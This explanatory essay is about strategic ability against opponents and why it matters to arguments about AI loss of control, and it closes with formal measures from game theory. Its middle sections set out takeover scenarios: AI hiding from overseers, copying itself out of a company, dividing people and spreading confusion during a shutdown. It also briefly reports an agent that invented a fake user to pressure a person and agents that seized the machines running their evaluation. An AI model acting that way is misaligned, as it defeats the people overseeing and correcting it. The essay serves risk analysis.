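# The strategic ability of AI against intelligent opponents, and how to test it in contests of many parties

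## What is strategic ability, and how does an intelligent opponent change a problem?

Strategic ability is an agent's skill at reaching a goal while other intelligent agents try to stop it or pursue rival goals. People use it in chess, wage negotiations, lawsuits and wars, and computer scientists have long used games to study it in machines. An opponent is an agent that observes, predicts and adapts to stop another agent from reaching its goal.

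A thief trying to open a lock with four dials has 10,000 combinations to test, which takes about fourteen hours at five seconds a try. A combination that has failed once will go on failing, so every try leaves him fewer to test. Now suppose the owner can change the combination whenever she likes. If she resets it at random after each try, the average number of tries only doubles, from about 5,000 to 10,000, but the thief is no longer certain to finish. After 10,000 tries, the lock is still shut in more than a third of cases. An owner who watches the thief can do much better. If she notices that he is working upwards from 0000, she can reset the lock to a number he has already passed. She can also hide that she has noticed him, and call the police while he is still trying combinations.

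The thief can think too. He may stop trying combinations in ascending order, give up on the dials and look at the hinges, or telephone the owner and pretend to be her locksmith. The owner then has the harder job, because she has to guard the door and the window and avoid being deceived, while he needs only one of these defences to fail. Each now faces an opponent who hides information, predicts the other's plan, adapts to it and attacks the weakest point.

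The mathematician Norbert Wiener drew this line with a pair of devils in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). The Augustinian devil stands for nature. It may take all of a scientist's resources to work out, but it will not then change its ways merely to confuse the scientist again. The Manichaean devil keeps its policy secret and changes it at the first sign that someone is discovering it. Wiener drew a practical consequence from this. A physicist can repeat a failed experiment and lives by their best moments, whereas a chess player who makes one mistake in front of an alert adversary loses the game, and so lives by their worst. It follows that average performance is a poor guide to performance against an opponent, who has some say in which moments count. (There are cases in between. Bacteria adapt to an antibiotic without predicting anything.)

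Game theory is the mathematical study of such situations, and its founding book is von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines the field as the study of how agents' interacting choices produce outcomes, including outcomes that none of them intended. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1960) took his sense of the word "strategy" from game theory. In a game of strategy, unlike a game of skill or chance, each player's best action depends on what the others do. Schelling applied this idea to strikes, nuclear deterrence, disciplining children and buying houses.

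### The component skills

Strategic ability consists of several skills, and an agent may have some without the rest. One is modelling other minds. Schelling quotes Keynes on a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces out of a hundred, and the prize goes to the reader whose picks come closest to the average preference. A sensible entrant ignores their own taste and picks the faces they expect the others to pick, knowing that the others are doing the same.

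In *VS-BENCH*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate this skill in AI models that read both images and text. They scored fifteen models on recognising what was on the screen in ten games, and separately on predicting the other players' next actions. The models date from 2025 or earlier and their scores are out of date, but the results show that the two abilities are evidently different. A version of Google's Gemini 2.5 running without step-by-step reasoning came second at reading the screen but thirteenth at predicting the players, where it got 29.0% right, compared with 23.0% for random guessing.

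The mathematician Kuhn noted in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* that poker falls within the general theory of games, although people commonly think it is beyond the reach of mathematics because concealment and bluffing look like matters of nerve. Norman, in *Bluffing as a mixed strategy*, describes von Neumann and Morgenstern's simple model, in which the first player bets with high and low hands but not with middling ones. The second player matches the bet if their own hand is high enough.

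Bluffing works better with the worst hands than with mediocre ones. A mediocre hand can win a showdown without a bet, and if the player does bet, an opponent with a weaker hand tends to fold, while one with a stronger hand stays in. A terrible hand can win only if the opponent folds. Bluffs are useful even when they fail. As Wiener reports von Neumann's reasoning, if a player never bluffed, the opponent could be certain that a bet meant a strong hand and would not pay to see it. Norman found that the original solution breaks down once the first player can choose among many bet sizes. In Norman's replacement, the player bluffs at random with low hands, which gives an observer even less information.

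Another difficulty is getting an opponent to believe threats and promises. Schelling's example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller has little reason to believe him if he merely says he will pay "not a cent more." So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays over $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. Once the seller has seen the bet, the only choice left is to sell at $16,000 or not at all. Schelling calls this a commitment, and the buyer gains from it by giving up his freedom to pay more. A threat usually needs a commitment too, because the threatener typically has no wish to carry it out once it has failed. For example, a union that calls a ruinous strike over a few cents also hurts itself. Slantchev's lecture notes, *National Security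 Strategy* (2014), give three ways to make such pledges credible, which are restricting one's own freedom of action, changing one's own future payoffs (as the house buyer does) and manipulating risk.

Promises need the same support. A kidnapper may want to free a prisoner who sincerely promises to keep quiet, but he cannot rely on the promise because the prisoner will have every reason to talk once free. Schelling suggests that the prisoner commit a shameful act in front of the kidnapper, who could then reveal it if the prisoner talked.

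One of the simplest games in von Neumann and Morgenstern is about coalitions. Three players each name one of the other two. If two of them name each other, each wins half a point and the third player loses one point. Cleverness at the moment of choosing doesn't help, because the rules treat all three players alike and give no one a reason to prefer either partner. The outcome depends on an agreement made beforehand, and the skill lies in being one of the two players who make it.

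Strategic ability also includes gathering resources, which matters in any contest long enough for an early advantage to grow. This is easy to observe in *real-time strategy* games, where players collect materials, build armies and fight all at once. *RTSGameBench* (2026), a test of AI models in such games, reports who won and each player's share of the resources gathered and spent, army strength, enemies destroyed and map in view, where 0.5 is an even share. The separate figures are useful because a player can gather the most resources and still lose by spending them late or on the wrong things.

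The last ability is revising a plan under attack. In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026), AI systems wrote programs to play twelve competitive games against an archive of 1,920 programs written by people. They chose opponents, studied replays and rewrote their own programs within a fixed number of games. They learned from other players' matches as well as their own. They generally performed worse in games with more complicated rules, which suggests that some failures came from misunderstanding the game rather than from poor strategy.

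### Opposed and mixed interests, two parties and many

Chess is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Most conflicts are not zero-sum. Schelling coined the term "mixed-motive game" for contests in which the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. He regarded pure conflict as a special case that would arise almost only in a war of complete extermination. A strike, a price war and a nuclear standoff can all end in ways that both sides want to avoid.

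Whether a game is zero-sum or has mixed motives determines which skills are useful. In a two-player zero-sum game, players can bluff but can't deter each other by threatening mutual harm, because any outcome that is worse for one is better for the other. Schelling gives an example of what mixed motives allow. Two projects cost 3 each, and each is worth 2 to Ann and 4 to Bob (the names are added here). If the projects are considered separately, neither is worth the cost to Ann, so Bob pays for both and gains 2, while Ann gains 4 without paying. But if Bob can tie the projects together and convincingly threaten to drop both unless Ann pays for one, she will prefer paying 3 for a benefit of 4 to getting nothing. Her gain falls to 1 and Bob's rises to 5. The projects and the total gain of 6 are unchanged, so Bob's extra 3 comes entirely from how he arranged the bargaining.

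With a third party, promises and betrayals matter again. The payoffs in the three-player naming game sum to zero, but any two players have a common interest against the third. A commitment that depends on a third party also holds only as long as that party refuses to deal with the other side. Schelling points out that the seller of the house can offer the person who holds the buyer's bet a modest sum to release the buyer from it.

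The mathematics also loses some of its grip. Forgó, in *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory*, describes two separate constructions. For two players in a zero-sum game there is the minimax theorem, which assures each of them a certain average result whatever the other does. For larger groups that can make side payments there are "stable sets" of possible divisions of the gains, and these do not single out one division as the outcome. In the naming game the theory allows for any of the three pairs and cannot predict which will form. (How to define success precisely in such settings is a question for later.)

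Adding participants also makes a problem harder because the possible combinations of actions multiply with each one. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) lists this among the difficulties of a capture-the-flag competition between teams of three boats, along with opponents who change. If each of the six boats had ten possible moves, there would be a million combinations at every step. In the researchers' early attempts, programs trained by trial and reward failed to outperform handwritten rules.

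### Language models, agents, harnesses and self-play

For a long time, machines with strategic skill were each built for a particular game. *GENSTRAT* (2026) contrasts these specialised systems, such as AlphaZero for board games and Libratus for poker, with the general-purpose language models that researchers now test on many games. AlphaZero learned by self-play, which means training a system by having it play against copies of itself. It starts with near-random moves, plays many games, shifts towards the choices that led to wins, and repeats. Because the copy improves along with the learner, the learner always has an opponent of about its own strength, but never one with a different approach. Xu and colleagues also use self-play for scoring, where a finished model plays against itself without learning from the games.

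A language model is a program that takes in text (and often images) and produces text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large collection of numbers set during training and unchanged by ordinary use. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps. At each step, it receives a description of the situation, chooses an action and observes the result. A language model cannot by itself move a chess piece or send a diplomat a message, so an agent that runs on one needs software, called the harness, to give the model the state of the game, a memory and tools, and to carry out its moves.

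The harness, the software that supports a model, affects its play more than one might expect. A harness that records every promise each player has broken will make the same model a shrewder ally than one that keeps no record of the previous round. In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* the weights stay fixed throughout, so any improvement in an agent during the competition comes from the programs it has written and the supporting software. A game result therefore reflects the model and its harness together, and further experiments are needed to separate their contributions.

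### Intelligence, power and hostility

Strategic ability overlaps with general intelligence, but people can have much of one and little of the other. Wiener used himself as an example because he did effective work in science but kept spoiling his chess through carelessness at critical moments. Game scores can also reflect abilities unrelated to opponents. According to *MINDGAMES* (2026), a public arena for language models, its rankings in the word game Codenames mix strategic ability with the ability to follow the rules. A model that keeps making illegal moves will rank low however well it understands the other players.

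Strategic ability is different from the power a player already holds. A chess player who starts with an extra queen will usually beat an equally skilled opponent, so the win is not evidence of skill. The natural check is to have the two swap sides and play again. Schelling argued that money, physical strength and even intelligence are not always advantages in bargaining, because a threat has no effect on someone who cannot understand it, and a government too weak to collect its own taxes may get aid that a stronger one would not. The skill lies in noticing when such a limitation is useful and making sure the other side can see it, not in the weakness itself.

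Strategic ability does not require hostility. Schelling attached no hostile meaning to the word "threat", since friends who negotiate also rely on the possibility of not agreeing, much as a shopkeeper relies on the possibility of "no sale". A mediator arranging a ceasefire and a lawyer defending an innocent client both need most of the skills in this section. A high score against opponents is evidence of what a model is able to do, not of its propensity, which is what it tends to do.

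## Why does loss of control depend on strategic ability?

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. In a takeover, which is one form of it, AI systems overpower human institutions and decide what happens. The argument that a takeover could happen has three premises:

1. An AI system has goals that conflict with what people want.
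2. People notice what it is doing and resist.
3. The AI prevails over their resistance.

Whether an AI system's goals conflict with people's is a matter of propensity, and a weak system can have such a conflict as easily as a strong one. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2026) gives a common reason to expect this conflict. Developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, and an agent may learn to seek power and hide what it has done because that earns it more reward.

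People could resist an AI by switching off servers, cancelling passwords, arresting accomplices or sending troops to a data centre. They can do these things only once they know something is wrong, so the AI might try to win by keeping them from finding out. Hiding from them takes strategic skill only when they are looking.

The argument depends on strategic ability because it claims that the AI prevails. That claim compares two sides, so an AI could improve every month and still lose to people whose defences improved faster. Success at unopposed tasks does not establish that an AI would prevail. BetaKit (2026) reports that Christiano said in November 2026 that AI had helped mathematics advance more in October than in the previous decade. But a mathematical problem, like Wiener's Augustinian devil, does not adapt to defeat the solver. A system can fail at a proof a thousand times and still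 get full credit for the attempt that works, whereas an AI that fails to seize a data centre warns the people who would want to stop its next attempt.

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025) sets out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if developers build it with present methods. It defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic and military ones. Such a system would by definition be a better strategist than humans, so the open question is whether AI progress will produce one. The evidence it gives includes the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Go has two players, fixed rules and no hidden information, so it is quite different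 from a struggle with governments.

### Bostrom, Carlsmith and Karnofsky

The philosopher Nick Bostrom treated strategy as a separate ability in *Superintelligence* (2014). He listed six tasks at which an AI might be so good that it would have a "superpower": improving its own intelligence, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Strategizing means planning and forecasting in pursuit of distant goals, and Bostrom noted that it would help an AI overcome intelligent opposition. Social manipulation would help it recruit human supporters, or persuade the guards of a confined system to let it out.

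In Bostrom's takeover scenario, an AI that is good at designing AI improves itself until it has the other superpowers, including strategizing. It then prepares in secret, and acts openly only when it is strong enough not to need secrecy. The AI gains its strategic skill as a by-product of research ability, without anyone training it in strategy, and many later arguments share this assumption.

Joseph Carlsmith, also a philosopher, put numbers on the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Carlsmith divided it into six claims about the period up to 2070, and estimated the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

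| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build advanced AI that plans and understands the value of power | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that do | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
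| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. The claim that power-seeking grows until humanity has lost power is the one that requires the AI to prevail over resistance. If an AI that faced this resistance were certain to win, the original 5% would rise to about 13%. If it had a one in 25 chance, the 5% would fall to about 0.5%. A good measure of strategic ability could therefore change the estimate a great deal, even if it provided no information about an AI's goals.

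The systems Carlsmith describes have "strategic awareness", which is different from strategic ability. A system with strategic awareness plans with a reasonably accurate picture of what it would gain from power over people and its surroundings. It could still lack the skill to win that power, just as a beginner at chess can know that a queen is valuable and still lose it. Carlsmith also required the systems to outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, engineering, persuasion or political strategy, but a system could meet that requirement through engineering alone.

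Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs could defeat humanity without superhuman cunning. He estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That many copies, with ordinary human skills, could earn money, do research, recruit human allies and set up computers beyond the reach of the authorities.

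In this argument, each AI can be much less capable, but the argument depends on the copies working together. If they share a goal and trust one another, people face something like a single opponent with a very large staff. If some copies would rather deal with people than with the other copies, the contest has many parties, and people's skill at making alliances matters more.

### "Strategically superhuman" agents

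Familiar milestones such as "artificial general intelligence" don't specify which abilities would put people in danger. The online essay *Not all capabilities will be created equal* instead proposes a warning threshold based on strategy. An AI agent would reach it by becoming "strategically superhuman", meaning better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. Comparing the agent with groups makes sense because an AI attempting a takeover would face governments and companies.

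The relevant skills are those of world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen. They include predicting people and organisations, persuading them, building coalitions, and gathering resources over years while adjusting the plan. An agent could be poor at much else, such as solving a Rubik's Cube with robot hands, because it could pay someone else to do it. The essay's central claim is that AI agents will not pose existential risks until they reach human level at strategy, but probably will soon afterwards.

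Commenters questioned the word "superhuman", arguing that people who plan and negotiate with AI tools become better strategists. This raises the threshold, so AI might grow arbitrarily powerful without ever crossing it. The essay's author accepted this and added that crowdfunding had also let people coordinate in new ways. The author agreed that people might in principle stay ahead like this, but did not count on it, since an AI could adopt many of the same improvements, though not brain implants.

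Another commenter doubted that humanity would have lost just because a capable agent existed on a laptop with very little money. The author replied that the definition covers what an agent can do in its actual situation, so an agent that lacks the resources to rival the best human groups does not qualify.

That reply makes the threshold harder to use. If the definition counts money and access as well as skill, saying an agent has crossed the threshold is close to saying it could win. Nobody can safely test that by giving a model a real army. An experimenter can measure skill alone by giving every party an equal starting position, but the argument then needs another premise about the resources an AI would start with.

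The essay also considers whether an AI that improved itself through very fast AI research could become a superhuman strategist, since it would have almost no live contact with people during training. The author finds it implausible that this would prevent it. Christiano takes a similar view in *Paul Christiano*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026). In Patel's summary, even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left people very little chance of competing with it.

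### Christiano's lectures and interview

Christiano helped invent the training method that made modern chatbots possible, and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. In November he gave three Hinton Lectures in Toronto, and the following week he spoke to Patel. He was speaking only for himself each time.

In the lectures, Christiano defined an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, as humans do today. In that situation, Donald Trump would be as ineffective at stopping them as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. A takeover in this sense could happen without anyone dying, although Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die.

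The second lecture dealt with why an AI that tried to take over might succeed. Christiano expects AI to have advantages in hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. According to BetaKit, he said that if progress continues as it has since 2018, the world could in four years have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster. Only some of these advantages are strategic ability. Persuasion and politics belong to it, and so does hacking when the defenders react. Numbers and weapons are more like the extra queen in chess, because they help a player of any skill.

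Christiano also described how an AI could stop people from acting together. He said in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) that it could "recruit human allies" or "play off humans with conflicting goals". If a government took drastic steps to shut AI down, the AI could spread confusion, and people might not know whether AI was out of control or whether the government or technology companies were abusing it. Christiano added that people who stop using AI while their rivals keep using it also take a risk, so a shutdown would be hard to agree on even if AI did not interfere.

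In such a contest the AI does not have to beat everyone. As in von Neumann and Morgenstern's three-player game, much depends on who allies with whom, and an AI gains if its opponents fail to unite. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports a small real example from Christiano, in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude invented a fake user to pressure a person who stood in its way.

*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises the takeover scenario from the interview. A group of AI agents inside an AI company gains control of it and copies itself out. Billions of superhumanly capable copies then take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet, and finally overthrow the US government. Christiano thinks all this could happen within six to twelve months, though he considers the timing highly uncertain.

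The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expects many people to doubt the beginning of this story. They may accept that agents could seize a company's computers, as agents under test at OpenAI took over the machines running their evaluation, but doubt that this could grow into a takeover of the world. Mowshowitz finds the growth plausible, because agents that had compromised a company would try to protect their position. But he also lists ways it could stop. The AI might get its reward and seek nothing more, or decide the risk was too great, or people might notice while they could still undo the damage.

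Christiano's probabilities refer to different events and conditions. The September figures come from his personal statement, the coin flip from the first lecture, and the others from the interview.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control within one year | 4% | All things considered |
| 9 September | The same within three years | 15% | All things considered |
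| 9 November | AI takeover | "something like a coin flip" | Developers build AI in the fastest and easiest way |
| 16 November | AI takeover within one year | More like 10% than 1% | None stated |
| 16 November | AI takeover within one year | Significantly more than 10% | Developers go full speed without precautions |
| 16 November | Superintelligence within one year | About one in three | Development does not slow |

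He presents all of these estimates as judgements. In September he wrote that the numbers are his subjective beliefs and do not come from a model. In the lecture he added that there is no set of comparable past events from which to calculate a figure.

The figures for fast development are a takeover risk above 10% within a year and a one-in-three chance of superintelligence. If a takeover in that time would require superintelligence, dividing the first figure by the second gives a rough chance of more than 30% that superintelligence would lead to one. This chance depends on both whether the AI would try to take over and whether it would succeed, so it is not an estimate of strategic ability.

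The evidence that made Christiano expect faster progress comes mostly from work without opponents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) adds a test on freelance jobs of about ten hours, in which the share that AI completed acceptably rose from under 2% to around 40% within a year. Christiano put the chance that progress will keep accelerating at about two-thirds, up from 50% two months earlier, while calling the data low-confidence. This is good evidence that powerful AI may come soon, but it doesn't support the claim that AI would prevail over people unless strategic ability improves along with the other abilities.

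### How official definitions treat the ability

Governments and institutes use "loss of control" to cover much more than takeover. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviews definitions of the term and shows that they differ on how capable the AI must be. Some researchers mean AI that is more intelligent than humans, and others mean superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine".

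None of the quoted definitions mentions strategic ability, but some imply more of it than others. The Gladstone Action Plan comes closest, since it describes an AI so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". The research organisation RAND describes a failure of human oversight to constrain an AI adequately, which could happen because the overseers were careless. A bill that two US senators introduced in 2025 lists many alternatives, including subverting a shutdown mechanism and behaving contrary to instructions, the second of which a faulty program can do.

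The definitions also differ on whether people could regain control. The International AI Safety Report counts a loss of control only when people have no clear path to regaining it, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible. Strategic ability matters more under the stricter definition, because an AI that works against each attempt at recovery is harder to bring back under control than one that is just broken.

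*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, defines loss of control as an AI departing so far from its authorised limits that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results. It proposes monitoring seven warning signs. Five involve strategic ability, because the AI is working around people in some way: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation and acquiring resources without permission, which includes recruiting human help. The other two, goals that generalise badly to new situations and behaviour that drifts over time, can appear in a system with no strategic skill.

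Stix and colleagues recommend basing safeguards on where people deploy an AI, what resources it can use and what it has permission to do. They do not rely on measuring its abilities, because researchers understand so little about which ones lead to loss of control. But they warn that a future AI could manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more resources and permissions, so strategic ability still matters under this approach.

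### Routes that need little strategy

People can lose control of an AI without facing an opponent. Stix and colleagues distinguish AI that pursues the wrong goals from what they call pure malfunction, and expect that malfunctions might still occur even if researchers learned how to give AI the right goals. Suppose an AI runs a region's electricity supply and a fault makes it shut down power stations faster than engineers can restart them. The damage could be enormous, but the fault would not counter the engineers' attempts to fix it, so the AI's score in a contest against opponents would be a poor measure of the danger.

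People could also lose control by handing over decisions to AI little by little. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think loss of control will most likely emerge gradually, as AI systems gain influence over social and economic life. According to BetaKit, Christiano predicted that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on AI to review other AI. Competition also encourages people to hand over decisions. A bank that has staff check every loan may lose business to one that lets an AI decide in seconds, and after some years neither bank may have anyone who can assess loans. Customers and regulators could then want control back but have no practical way to take it, even though no AI had outwitted them.

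The handover route also weakens the premise that people notice and resist, because they may notice each step and still accept it to save money. An AI with hostile goals would then already hold the passwords and run the machines, so it would need less skill.

A person with hostile goals could use the same position. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an interview with the researcher Tom Davidson, considers leaders who use AI to seize power and gradually get around democratic checks. AI could help them through persuasion and strategy at the level of human leaders, superhuman hacking, and military robots that outfight soldiers. Even if the AI always obeyed its owners, the public would still lose control to whoever commands it.

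An AI might also win through its technological lead alone. Field reports that Hinton compared supervising a much more intelligent AI to asking a five-year-old to supervise a very tough adult. The adult would not need to be clever to get the upper hand. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil discuss future AIs that far exceed humans in both number and cognitive power. One of their main disagreements is about how well such AIs would treat people, which is a question about the AIs' goals. Because the AIs' lead would be so large, both can discuss this without considering how skilled the AIs would be in a contest.

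However, an AI would first have to build up such a lead. In Kokotajlo's forecast, as Rodriguez summarises it, the main limit on human-level AI in data centres would be its lack of physical bodies and infrastructure. Robot factories take time to build and are hard to hide, and people could stop the work while they were still stronger. To get through that period, an AI would need either the strategic ability to conceal its purpose or keep its opponents divided, or people willing to build the factories for it. The skill a takeover requires therefore depends on how much people have already handed over to AI and how closely they are watching it, so no single score marks the point at which an AI becomes dangerous.

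## How can success against opponents be defined precisely?

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, set out to measure the intelligence of any agent, whether a person, a fly or a computer program. They defined intelligence informally as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and then expressed this as a formula. Strategic ability is also an ability to achieve goals, so their formula is a good starting point, but it needs changing to account for opponents.

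### Averaging over environments and opponents

In Legg and Hutter's set-up, an agent sends actions to an environment, which returns observations and rewards. One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps both coins after a correct guess. The environment determines what earns a reward, so anyone who describes the environment has also described the goal. The intelligence of an agent π is

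Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it excels in one fairly complex environment and fails in nearly all the others.

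No program can compute K for every environment, so the formula is a definition and not a practical test. The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance across many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

The weights matter even more when there are opponents. The formula treats an opponent as part of the environment, so chess against a beginner and chess against a world champion are two environments with different weights. If the shortest program for one environment is 20 bits longer than for the other, that environment gets about a millionth of the weight. The weights don't depend on how often the agent will meet each opponent, or even on how strong the opponent is. For example, a program that plays perfect chess by searching every possible continuation is quite short,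 though far too slow to use. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, add that an environment picked at random under such a definition would almost never contain any social behaviour.

The choice of opponents can reverse the ranking of two players. Suppose Carla beats every beginner at chess and loses to every master, while David beats 80% of beginners and 40% of masters. If nine opponents in ten are beginners and the rest are masters, Carla wins 90% of her games and David wins 76%. If half the opponents are masters, Carla wins 50% and David wins 60%.

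Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo therefore make the other agents an explicit part of the definition. In slightly simplified notation, their score is

S(π) = Σ w(μ) × w(i, μ) × w(l) × R(π, μ, i, l)

The sum runs over games μ, the seats i the agent could occupy in each game, and the line-ups l of other agents in the remaining seats. R is the average reward the agent can expect in each combination, and each w is a weight that the test designer must choose. When the weights add up to 1, S is the agent's expected achievement over a specified distribution of situations and opponents. This is a workable definition of strategic ability, provided that the line-ups include agents who oppose the one under test, because clever agents make a game harder as opponents but easier as teammates.

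Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure of intelligence for machines, unlike an IQ score, which they noted only compares a person with a larger group. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo accept that social intelligence is relative, and observe that a lion good at chasing zebras may be worse at chasing other prey. So a claim such as "this model is a superhuman strategist" is incomplete unless it specifies the opponents and the contest.

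Results against a single opponent are rarely enough to measure strategic ability. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) proves that, in any one environment that always responds to the same actions in the same way, an agent that ignores everything it observes can match the score of any other agent. For example, if a chess program always gives the same reply to the same moves, anyone who has memorised one win against it can win every time without knowing how to play chess.

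Choosing a varied set of strong opponents is circular, because the tester needs to know how strong they are before having a test of strength. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo describe a way around this in which the tester starts with an arbitrary set of agents, gives more weight to those that perform well, and repeats the process. Ratings calculated from match results deal with the same problem in practice, but they too depend on who has played whom.

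### Guarantees and exploitability in rock-paper-scissors

In a two-player zero-sum game, one useful quantity doesn't depend on the opponent at all, namely the result a player can guarantee. Let f(x, y) be the first player's average payoff when she uses strategy x and her opponent uses strategy y. For each x there is a worst case, the lowest payoff that any y could give her. If she picks the strategy with the best worst case, she has a guarantee. Her opponent can likewise look for the strategy that puts the lowest ceiling on her payoff. As *Nash Equilibrium and Minimax Theorems via Variational Tools of Convex Analysis* (2024) explains, her guarantee can never be higher than his ceiling. Von Neumann's minimax theorem establishes that the two are equal when each player has finitely many moves and may choose among them at random:

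max over x of min over y of f(x, y) = min over y of max over x of f(x, y)

Game theorists call this common number the value of the game.

In rock-paper-scissors, let a win be worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A player who has to commit to one shape can guarantee only −1, because a perfectly informed opponent will choose the shape that beats it. For the same reason, an opponent who has to commit to one shape can't hold her below 1. If both may choose at random, each can play every shape a third of the time, so the most she can guarantee and the least the opponent can hold her to are both an average of 0.

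The table shows what an opponent gains from each reply to a player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

| Opponent's reply | Against rock (½) | Against paper (¼) | Against scissors (¼) | Average gain per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +0.25 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.25 |

The opponent's best response, the strategy that does best against this player, is to play paper every time, since mixing in other shapes would reduce the gain. The player then loses 0.25 points per game on average, or about 250 points over 1,000 games. This average loss is the player's exploitability, the amount that a perfectly informed opponent could gain.

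The same calculation works for any mixture. If a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, an opponent gains r − s by always playing paper, s − p by always playing rock, and p − r by always playing scissors. These gains add up to zero, so at least one is positive unless all three are zero, which happens only when r, p and s are equal. The equal mixture is therefore the only strategy with an exploitability of 0.

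However, the equal mixture also wins nothing on average, even against someone who plays rock every time. Taking advantage of a weak opponent is a separate skill. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) measured the two skills separately in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They used 43 programs from competitions held around 2000, some deliberately weak, and had them play matches of 1,000 rounds.

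| Player | Average winnings per match | Most that any of the 43 programs won from it |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 |
| Equal mixture | 0 | 9 |
| Phasenbott | 232 | 112 |
| Greenberg | 288 | 4 |

(The equal mixture shows 9 in the last column instead of 0 because of chance in the matches.) Phasenbott was good at beating weak programs but was vulnerable to a well-chosen opponent. Greenberg, which won the second competition, did well in both respects. It extends an earlier winner that kept several predictions of the opponent's next move. For each prediction, that earlier program worked out the move that would beat it, the move that would beat the opponent's answer to that, and so on. It then played the move from whichever line of reasoning had done best so far.

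Greenberg's low figure in the last column means only that none of these 43 programs found a serious weakness. When Lanctot and colleagues trained new programs to beat each of the old ones, the average loss they could inflict rose from 316 to 420. Measuring exploitability exactly requires searching every possible counter-strategy, so in large games researchers can usually establish only a lower bound on how exploitable a player is.

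The two skills also conflict. Suppose you believe your opponent is the player who favours rock. If you are right, playing paper every time gains you 0.25 per game, but an opponent who has misled you can switch to scissors and take 1 per game. You can compromise by playing paper in a fifth of the games and the equal mixture in the rest, which reduces the gain to 0.05 and the possible loss to 0.2. The possible loss is four times the gain however often you play paper, so the gamble is worthwhile only if you are more than 80% sure you have read your opponent correctly.

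Researchers on *safe opponent exploitation* look for strategies that profit from an opponent's mistakes while guaranteeing at least the value of the game. This is impossible in a single game of rock-paper-scissors, because a player who does anything other than play each move with equal probability loses the guarantee. It is possible in poker, where some mistakes lose money even to a cautious opponent, but full-scale poker is too large to compute a perfectly safe strategy. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, therefore replace the value of the game with the worst result the player could get from their own approximate strategy. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) uses smaller games, in which a computer can calculate exactly how exploitable each strategy would make the player, and uses that figure to decide how far to exploit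 the opponent.

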